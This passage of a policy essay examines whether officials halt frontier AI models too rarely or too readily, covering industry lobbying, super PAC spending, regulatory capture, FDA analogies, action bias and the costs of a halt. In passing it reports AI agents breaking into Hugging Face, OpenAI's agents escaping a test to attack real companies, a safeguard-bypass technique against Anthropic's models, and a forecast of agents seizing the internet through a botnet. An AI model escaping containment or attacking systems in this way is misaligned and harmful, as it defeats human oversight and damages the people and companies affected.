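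For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems policymakers work on, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The interviewees worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These are the impressions of a small group, gathered before any official had forced a frontier model off the market, so they are better evidence about policymaking than about halts.

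Stronger evidence comes from older research on other industries. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2006 article by Yackee and Yackee, *A Bias Towards Business?*, which compared more than 30 draft federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with the final versions and with almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that businesses asked for, but not in the direction that other commenters asked for. An official would probably not wait for public comments before ordering an emergency halt, but the rules that define when officials may order one would often be open to comment first.

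Officials' ignorance doesn't always favour the industry, because officials who cannot judge a model for themselves may either accept companies' reassurances or suddenly stop trusting any of them. In June 2026 Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, criticised the Trump administration for dismissing AI's risks and so doing no preparatory work and hiring no experts. He said this led to an overreaction to predictable problems and an "almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which cited Politico.

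### Election money

In the United States, the most visible pressure comes from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the AI industry's committees to a cryptocurrency super PAC called Fairshake, which built up a huge fund, punished candidates who opposed the regulation it wanted, and gave money to allies in both parties. This is close to what Dal Bó and Di Tella describe, except that Fairshake also used favours.

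The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. An opposing network, Public First, favors stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

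Much of this spending focused on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores before the Democratic primary in June, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

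The attack was plainly meant as a warning. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them. But it is unclear what other politicians learned from the race. They saw that writing an AI safety law could attract $8 million of hostile advertising, but also that somebody would spend even more to defend them, and that the voters then chose another candidate who wanted AI safety rules.

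After that race the industry became more cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Their largest spending in such a race supported Darline Graham, a Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Stan puts that support at $4.8 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. In Colorado, Public First's side spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman, who then lost.

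Defeats like these hurt a group that relies on threats more than one that relies on favours. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown, and the head of Coinbase, one of its backers, boasted that opposing the industry was a good way to end a career. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, but Brown won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the crypto committees' leverage came from legislators' fear of the committees' dominance, and that this dominance is now much diminished. AI committees built on the same model have the same weakness. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

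None of these candidates had the authority to order a halt, and winning would not have given it to them. A member of Congress can vote to create that authority or to deny it to others, but cannot order a company to withdraw a model. The election spending is therefore evidence about lawmaking.

The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The super PAC supports President Trump, who could influence a halt. The donation did not stop his administration from pressing OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners that officials had approved.

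### Lobbying the people who can order a halt

Lobbyists, unlike super PACs, deal directly with the departments that can act. Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million in payments to lobbying firms for AI-related work in 2025. The count includes filings in which AI was only one of several subjects, but leaves out lobbying by companies' own staff.

Company disclosures show that frontier developers are spending more on lobbying, though still less than the older technology giants. The figures below come from Fortune (2026), Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

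| Federal lobbying in 2026 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That was about as much as the $5.8 million it spent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

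Little of this money went to lobbying about halts. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency and energy, among other subjects. Anthropic's filings are more relevant because they cover export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Axios reports that the company's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the same quarter that the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic was therefore lobbying officials who had the authority to order a halt and were using it.

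The department lifted the controls within weeks, as the industry view would predict. But it might also have done so because Anthropic had dealt with the officials' concern or because the order had been a mistake. And the department had issued the order even though Anthropic was on course to spend more on lobbying in six months than in all of 2025.

At the time, the companies seemed to fear the government, rather than the reverse. PYMNTS reported that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House to explain its policy in case they ended up under export controls themselves. One policy adviser described the leading developers as "walking on eggshells". Dal Bó and Di Tella's policymakers have no way to threaten the pressure group, but companies may hesitate to harass an official who could use a broad, vaguely defined power to take their next model off the market.

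### Lobbying over who gets the power

Companies have had clearer effects on laws, and California's SB 1047 is the best documented case. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic proposed changes. After legislators adopted several of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

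Those changes narrowed the state's power to intervene early. The original bill let the attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. In August 2024 legislators removed that power, as Anthropic had suggested, although the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. They also dropped a proposed agency for frontier models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Newsom had no power to halt a model, but signing the bill would have given other people a role in stopping one. Two years later, Newsom's administration recommended an emergency shutdown power of its own. This looks like the delay that *Capture by Threat* predicts, but by then AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and Newsom was near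 the end of his final term, so the change has several possible explanations.

Companies have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Several of the largest technology companies supported the ban, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

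Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, could abolish halt authority without any debate about a particular model. It could also be part of a trade, as in the Senate draft, under which the industry would accept one strong federal authority in return for avoiding fifty state ones.

Companies in Europe have lobbied the European Commission, which now has the clearest authority to order a halt. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked it to postpone major parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission said publicly that it would not delay the Act, and the first duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. The request concerned the Act's dates and duties. The Commission would consider different evidence, and probably face much less publicity, when deciding whether to make a company withdraw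 a particular model.

The American evidence supports a narrower version of the industry-pressure view. Organised pressure helps to explain why so few officials have clear authority to order a halt. There is much less evidence that it has stopped officials who had that authority from using it.

### Why spending does not prove influence

A political committee can make itself look powerful by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. White found that its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

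Donations and votes can be linked even if donations don't change votes, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, donations either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against what the donors wanted. Lobbying budgets can also grow because companies expect regulation. POGO connects the latest rise with bipartisan criticism of AI and the prospect of new rules, so the spending may be a sign that the industry is losing.

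Defenders of the industry view can reply that a threat to spend money against officials can work without the money being spent. If every official gave in, the attack fund would go unspent, and a researcher would find no link between spending and decisions. This is a fair point about the limits of the data, but it also means that any level of spending, including none, is compatible with capture. Supporters of the industry view therefore need some other kind of evidence.

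The industry is also divided. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down together under outside scrutiny and for democratic governments to coordinate safety standards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, thinks AI's risks are overblown. President Trump sided with Huang and called the warnings a hoax.

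The president was publicly refusing what most of the leading developers asked for, so it is hard to argue that they had captured him. Two weeks later, the White House and six companies agreed on an accord instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord suited a president who disliked regulation and any company that preferred voluntary commitments to government orders.

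Companies' public statements can differ from how their money is spent. Altman supported a slowdown while OpenAI's president was helping to fund a network that campaigns for light regulation. A chief executive can also sincerely want all companies to slow down together but still fight an order that applies to only one. So companies that disagree about safety rules in general may react similarly when an official is about to stop their own model.

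Developers do not have all the organised money on their side. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could come under pressure from professions and industries that AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and media companies. Some already lobby heavily. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. These groups mostly want copyright protection, but a halt could help them too. If they campaigned for one, the politics would move from Wilson's entrepreneurial type towards a contest between interest groups.

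### Is the call for a slowdown itself capture?

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that companies with an early lead wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks argued that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He also suspected them of worrying about lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. According to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), some members of Congress have similar suspicions about Anthropic. The article quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, as saying that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

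The accusation has a respectable basis in Stigler, who listed barriers to new competitors among the things industries try to obtain from governments. But a company with honest fears might make the same request. If only one developer stops, the others carry on, which is why Amodei said voluntary action by a single company would not be enough. Since both motives lead to the same public statement, we cannot tell from the statement which one a company has.

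Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought people were too quick to allege capture whenever an industry liked a policy. Their book sets a three-part standard of proof. The accuser has to give an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, show that the industry tried to move policy away from that interest, and show that policy did move away from it and towards the industry's. They also distinguish capture that builds barriers against competitors from "corrosive" capture, which weakens regulation. Sacks alleges the first kind, and people who think the industry prevents halts allege the second.

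The evidence for corrosive capture is strongest on intention. Leading the Future openly wants lighter rules, and it spent millions against a legislator who had written stricter ones. The other two parts of the charge are harder to prove. To show that capture prevented a halt, one would have to identify a model that an official had the power to stop, show that a halt was justified given what the official knew, and show that the official would have ordered it without the industry's intervention. No public case meets all three conditions. The June 2026 order counts against the charge, at least for that administration in that month.

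SB 1047 comes closer to showing industry pressure making officials hold back. Legislators made a specific change that Anthropic asked for, which left the attorney general with less power to act before a disaster. It is debatable whether this moved the bill away from the public interest, because a power to sue before any harm had happened might also have led to pointless lawsuits over vague standards. Anthropic then gave the amended bill qualified support, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid regulation altogether.

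Sacks's charge is weaker on the evidence so far. Anthropic has paid to influence the debate. Earle counts $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, and Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. The donations show that Anthropic wants stricter rules, but not that it wants them in order to exclude competitors. The president rejected the slowdown and no new barrier exists, so the third part of the standard is not met, and Sacks has described at most an attempt.

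A rule's design would be better evidence than anyone's motives. The revenue and computing thresholds in the Lieu–Moran kill switch bill would burden the leaders and exempt most newcomers. A permit system that required every developer to pass costly tests before training a model would fit Sacks's description much better. A long freeze on all frontier development would be harder to classify, because it would protect the leaders' position but deprive them of products they expected to sell.

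Better records would help test both charges. American lobbying reports list the agencies a company contacted and the subjects it raised, but the company does not have to state what it asked for. A developer that urged the Commerce Department to leave its own model alone could file the same report as one that urged the department to stop a rival's.

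## The view that officials stop things too readily

Some critics of regulation agree that officials fear blame but think this fear makes them stop things too readily. Their main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug to Americans. The critics mostly accuse FDA officials, who also worry about their careers, of keeping good drugs off the market. If these critics are right, and AI officials face similar incentives, we should expect them to halt AI too often.

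### Patients who die waiting

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the agency, uses an imaginary boy to explain the argument. If a newly approved drug kills him, television reporters interview his parents, and the officials who approved it share the blame. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors may never learn that the drug existed. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has an incentive to keep asking for more evidence.

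Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, says the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. By his account, his supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. The agency still approved the insulin in 1982, about five months after the application.

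The critics add that the agency tends to correct bad approvals, because a harmful drug leads to complaints and investigations. When the agency blocks a good drug, patients who have never heard of it don't complain, so there is little pressure to reconsider.

People killed by an approved drug aren't always easier to identify than patients who die waiting for one. The drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) cites an FDA epidemiologist's estimate that Vioxx had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Heart attacks are common, so nobody could say which of these patients would have lived without the drug, but the scandal was still enormous.

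Patients waiting for a drug can also make themselves visible. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Later rules let companies win approval with indirect evidence that a drug worked, such as a change in a blood test.

Cohrssen and Miller (2016), in *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, think the FDA is still far too cautious. They say it withheld approval from eteplirsen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after asking its expert advisers narrow questions designed to get a negative answer. But the FDA had approved eteplirsen in September 2016, when a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers after a long campaign by patients' families.

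Deadlines have a similar effect. Carpenter said in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in when a review deadline arrives, and that the agency wants to avoid their criticism. Blame for delay is therefore weak only when no organised group is waiting for the drug.

### How often the agency is wrong

Carpenter and Ting built a formal model of approval in which a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can pay for tests whose results everyone sees, apply for approval, or give up. The regulator cannot always tell good products from those just below its standard, so it approves some bad ones and refuses some good ones.

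The balance depends partly on the cost of testing. When tests are expensive, a company with a weak product is tempted to apply early, so the regulator distrusts early applications and refuses more of them. It trusts companies more when they have kept paying for tests, so it approves more of their bad products.

When Carpenter and Ting tested the model on FDA decisions, they counted only bad approvals. Of 1,071 drugs approved since 1984, 6.1 per cent later left the market in at least one other highly developed country. They found no comparable way to count good drugs the agency had refused, because most drugs approved abroad eventually reach the United States, and a good drug that every country had turned down would be almost impossible to identify. Companies had submitted for approval only about 17 per cent of the 16,723 drugs whose clinical development the researchers could trace. Some of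 the rest may have been good drugs that their makers abandoned because they expected a refusal.

Critics of the FDA, like an official who has ordered a justified halt, cannot identify the people whose lives were at stake. The best-known estimate of deaths from delay is more than 10,000 a year, from the late arrival of one heart drug. Carpenter and Ting call the estimate plausible, but say that it lacked a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no study confirming it.

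In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked how strict the FDA should be, rather than counting deaths. Drug trials conventionally give a useless drug at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. Lowering this limit protects patients from useless drugs with side effects, but makes a good drug more likely to fail. A larger trial reduces both risks but gives more participants an inferior treatment. Using data on the harm caused by 25 of the deadliest diseases, they looked for the combination of trial size and strictness that would minimise expected harm to patients.

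The table shows the chance of passing that a useless drug would have under the best design. The figures for cirrhosis and hypertensive heart disease come from an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

| Disease | Usual limit | Best limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 23.9–27.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 2.5% | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 2.5% | 8.1% |
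| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 1.2–1.5% |

Trying a useless drug harms a patient with advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills almost everyone who has it, much less than missing one that works. The usual limit on the chance of approving a useless drug is about ten times too strict for this disease. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the limit is about twice as lenient as it should be. Commentary published by FEE, a free-market foundation, emphasises that the error towards leniency is much smaller than the error towards strictness.

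These results show that the FDA's standard is often too strict, but they are weaker evidence that fear of blame made it so. An agency afraid of harming identifiable patients should be especially careful with drugs for people who would probably have survived anyway, but the limit is too loose for those drugs. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest instead that drug trials borrowed their conventional limits from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

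### How the default directs blame

The FDA's critics and those who think fear of blame prevents AI halts can both be right. Doing nothing is safer for the official in both cases, but a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, while an AI model usually stays in use unless an official halts it.

The earlier worked example, with its invented figures, can show both. In it, society loses 50 units from a halt, and an official who must sign the order does so only when the danger is above 25 per cent.

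Now suppose the model cannot be released until the official signs an approval. An official who signs is certain to receive the 100 units of blame if a disaster follows, rather than 40 per cent likely. Refusing brings only 1 unit of blame, because customers hardly miss a product they have never used. The official therefore refuses whenever the chance of a disaster is above 1 per cent.

| | Disaster does 500 units of harm | Disaster does 10,000 units of harm |
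|---|---|---|
| Society should want the model stopped above | 10% | 0.5% |
| An official who must sign a halt stops it above | 25% | 25% |
| An official who must sign a release stops it above | 1% | 1% |

With the smaller disaster, two equally timid officials who have the same evidence may decide differently because one must sign a release and the other must sign a halt. If the danger is 5 per cent, the model should be available, but the official who must sign a release keeps it off the market. The official who must sign a halt makes the opposite mistake when the danger is 15 per cent, leaving a model running that should be stopped.

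With the larger disaster, even the official who must sign a release is too lenient, and approves models with a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance of causing it, because the harm is twenty times greater but the blame is the same. So a rule requiring permission may make officials too strict about ordinary harms without making them strict enough about catastrophes.

Pressure from organised applicants would make this official more lenient. If companies and their customers raised the blame for refusing from 1 unit to 10, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent. That threshold happens to be right for the smaller disaster but is twenty times too high for the larger one. AI developers could probably apply such pressure, although Cohrssen and Miller say drug companies hesitate to antagonise the FDA.

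American officials may already be moving from one default to the other. If the voluntary review has become the "de facto" licensing system that Conner describes, the officials who clear models are starting to resemble drug reviewers.

An official might stop a training run too readily but hesitate to withdraw a popular model. Stopping a training run takes away benefits that people have not yet received, perhaps including medical discoveries, and those who would have benefited are as invisible as patients waiting for an unapproved drug.

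The comparison with drugs is weaker for an industry-wide halt. The FDA considers one product at a time, usually with results from clinical trials, and refusing one drug leaves other companies free to carry on. An official who stopped all frontier development would face opposition from every leading company and would have much less evidence than the FDA does. Chaudhuri and Lo also argue that drug regulators face ethical dilemmas that regulators outside medicine do not, since refusing a good treatment leaves sick people without it.

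We also cannot assume that mistaken approvals of AI models can be corrected. A regulator can withdraw a harmful drug, but nobody can recall every copy of a model whose weights are free to download.

### Action bias

The default affects how much blame an official expects, but officials may also like taking action for its own sake. Psychologists call this "action bias", a preference for doing something even when doing nothing would serve as well or better.

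The best-known evidence comes from football. Bar-Eli, Azar, Ritov and colleagues examined 286 penalty kicks in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007). A goalkeeper has to decide where to go before seeing clearly where the ball is heading. Kickers sent 28.7 per cent of shots to the centre of the goal, but goalkeepers stayed there only 6.3 per cent of the time.

| Goalkeeper's choice | Share of kicks | Shots saved |
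|---|---|---|
| Jump left | 49.3% | 14.2% |
| Stay in the centre | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| Jump right | 44.4% | 12.6% |

The researchers think goalkeepers jump because everyone expects them to, so letting in a goal feels worse after standing still. This is the reverse of the omission bias in the vaccination study, which Ritov also co-wrote. Which bias appears seems to depend on what people expect someone to do.

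The goalkeepers' mistake may be smaller than it appears in the table. They stayed in the centre only 18 times and saved six of those kicks, so a few more goals would have lowered the save rate considerably. Kickers would also start aiming for the corners if goalkeepers stayed put more often.

Patt and Zeckhauser, in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (2000), studied the same preference using surveys about hypothetical environmental choices. They argue that preferring action is often sensible, but that people also do it in situations where it no longer helps. People like to bring about gains themselves, even when no one is watching. This may explain why politicians enjoy announcing new programmes, but it is less clear that it would make them order halts, because a successful halt produces no gain that the official can see.

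The most useful of these studies for predicting halts is *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), by Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues. In one experiment, participants read about two football coaches whose teams lost, one of whom had changed the team before the match. Participants thought the coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret if the teams had also lost their previous matches. They thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret if the teams had won them.

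If people judge officials in the same way, an official who orders a halt before anything has gone wrong is like the coach who changed a winning team. After a serious incident, they would expect the official who does nothing to feel more regret. The incident need not be a catastrophe. Lieu and Moran introduced their AI kill switch bill within days of the news that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face. But the participants were judging how much regret a coach would feel, and voters might blame an official who feels none.

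### Policy overreaction

In *Policy Overreaction* (2012), the political scientist Moshe Maor defines an overreaction as a policy whose real or perceived costs exceed its real or perceived benefits. Maor's later work argues that leaders sometimes overreact deliberately because they expect a political reward.

The word "perceived" causes trouble for halts, because even a justified halt can look like an overreaction when nobody sees its benefits.

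Drug regulation is a clearer case. In the early 1960s, thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Cohrssen and Miller point out that this requirement would not have prevented the tragedy, because the problem with thalidomide was its safety. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the new law cut the annual flow of new drugs by about 60 per cent, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*. Some of the missing drugs may have been useless ones that the law was meant to keep out, so the estimate alone doesn't show how much patients lost.

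As in this case, most evidence of overreaction comes from after a disaster, when officials have victims to point to and the public expects action. It is therefore weak evidence of whether officials would order a halt in response to a warning alone. They might do too little before a disaster and then overreact once it has happened, perhaps by stopping a harmless model because it resembles the one that caused the damage.

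The American swine flu campaign of 1976 is an exception, because officials were willing to act early. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Some of them then developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes temporary paralysis, and Congress and the press attacked the officials responsible. Those attacks would hardly encourage anyone considering a halt on frontier AI.

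### Emergency powers with few limits

Civil-liberties critics think officials will use a broad power too easily because little stops them. Their argument doesn't depend on officials being afraid.

Londoño (2026) makes this case in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño dislikes the FDA's methods but thinks the White House's handling of AI might be worse than an "FDA for AI", because the FDA at least has an established process, set by Congress and based on technical evidence about specific risks. In Londoño's view, the government issued its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models without a public standard or any clear way to challenge the decision, and companies that skip a supposedly voluntary review can then expect retaliation. In October, Londoño's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*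 (2026) added that the power to punish AI companies endangers constitutionally protected expression.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published a few days before that order, had already warned that under the voluntary review, the government and a developer could restrict a frontier model to a few "trusted partners" indefinitely, without anyone ordering a halt. The president's executive order doesn't define these partners, who get early access to the model, or limit how long the early-access stage may last.

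Just Security warns that such arrangements could let the White House reward allies and punish opponents. They may also benefit the leading developers, who could help write the rules and keep smaller competitors out. This would give the companies best able to challenge the government in court a reason not to do so.

The blame an official expects for ordering a halt depends on which company is being stopped. If the president dislikes the company, the official might gain credit instead of blame, and so may order a halt however small the danger. If the company is an ally, the president's anger could raise the threshold for a halt well above the 25 per cent in the worked example. The same official might therefore stop a fairly safe model and leave a dangerous one alone.

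The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* suggests that the June order was selective in this way. It says the technique for getting around the safeguards on Anthropic's models also worked on other public models, which the government left alone. But officials may have had classified reasons for treating the models differently, or may have acted on the first report they received.

The critics mostly describe one administration and one compulsory order, which is stronger evidence that officials can misuse a broad power than that they order too many halts overall. Secret criteria can also hide a failure to act, because outsiders who don't know what should trigger a halt can't tell when an official has ignored a trigger.

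## The view that holding back is sound judgement

An official may decline to order a halt after concluding that it would do more harm than good. From the outside, this official looks the same as one who fears blame or the industry, because both leave the model running. People who defend such decisions argue that nobody knows how great the danger is, that a halt would be very expensive, and that China could take the lead while American developers paused.

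### How uncertain the danger is

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made many AI developers more worried, but it did little damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes that nobody was hurt. But he thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An official can't check a forecast like this before deciding whether to order a halt, and may reasonably doubt it.

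People also disagree about what the incident showed. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post, quotes a commentator who thinks break-ins during tests show what a criminal could do with a model, but little about how it behaves in ordinary use, because the tests create situations that bring out bad behaviour. That is only partly reassuring, since OpenAI's agents got out of their test and attacked real companies.

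Surveys of experts don't settle whether holding back is sound judgement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites median forecasts of about a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, and data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of whom saw at least a one-in-ten chance of very large-scale disasters. The paper's own calculations use 15 per cent. These forecasts concern superintelligence, which may be years away, but an official has to judge the next model.

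In the earlier worked example, society should want a halt at 0.5 per cent, and even 5 per cent is ten times that. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to hold back. The case for holding back depends more on what society would lose from a halt and whether the halt would work.

### What a halt would cost

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and AI-driven business investment. AI companies have also promised to keep spending. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate it would need about 13 years of revenue to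 pay for them. If a halt stopped that revenue from growing, suppliers expecting the money would suffer too.

Many people with no connection to the industry would also lose money in a halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. If a halt reduced their value by a quarter, the whole market would fall by a tenth.

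A halt would destroy only part of the value these figures measure. A company that had to stop training could still sell access to its existing models, and its data centres could still run them. Imported chips count as investment but add nothing to gross domestic product, so a fall in investment would reduce output by less than the full amount. Withdrawing one company's model would cost a small fraction of what an industry-wide halt would. Share prices would also fall sharply if officials held back and a disaster followed.

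Some harms of a halt would never appear in the markets. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine that much, a year's halt would lead to deaths that earlier cures could have prevented.

### The lead over China

In June 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Other measures suggest a smaller lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford University report that found a performance gap of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models. It also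 quotes the bank JPMorgan's view that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released over the summer that anyone can download for free, came close to the American frontier.

If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a nine-month American halt would use up the entire lead Sacks described. American companies accuse Chinese ones of training models on the output of American models. If that is true, a halt would leave Chinese companies less to copy, and the lead might shrink by less.

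If the United States lost its lead, China might gain military and economic power, and the disaster that the halt was meant to prevent might come from a Chinese model instead. We can add both effects to the worked example, again with invented figures. Suppose a halt on all American frontier development does 500 units of harm, ten times as much as the smaller halt considered earlier, and losing the lead does another 500. Because developers abroad carry on, the halt has only a 25 per cent chance of preventing the disaster, which would still do 10,000 units of harm. The halt is worth ordering when the chance of disaster without it exceeds (500 + 500)/(0.25 × 10,000), or 40 per cent.

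| Halt on all frontier development | Total cost | Chance of preventing the disaster | Worth ordering above |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies only, and losing the lead is harmful | 1,000 | 25% | 40% |
| American companies only, and losing the lead is harmless | 500 | 25% | 20% |
| Every country takes part | 500 | 100% | 5% |

On these figures, an official who puts the danger at 15 per cent is right not to order an American halt. The expected harm is 1,500 units, but the halt would prevent only 375 of them and would cause losses of 1,000. This official cares only about the public, yet needs stronger evidence to act than the official who cared only about blame, who acted at 25 per cent. So a high threshold for acting does not in itself show that an official is timid.

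The same official should want a halt that every country joined, so the China argument supports seeking an agreement as well as not stopping alone. It is much weaker as an argument against stopping a single American company, because that company's domestic rivals would keep the lead.

### Other ways to reduce the danger

An official who rejects a halt can still act against AI's risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected defence against those risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Resilience could mean hospitals that fix vulnerable software within hours, or banks that can restore their records after an attack. Such defences would work against a downloaded Chinese model as well as an American one, whereas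 an American halt would not cover the Chinese model.

Resilience takes time to build, however. According to Axios, Sam Altman of OpenAI said developers might have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities. Resilience would also help less against a disaster too large for anyone to recover from.

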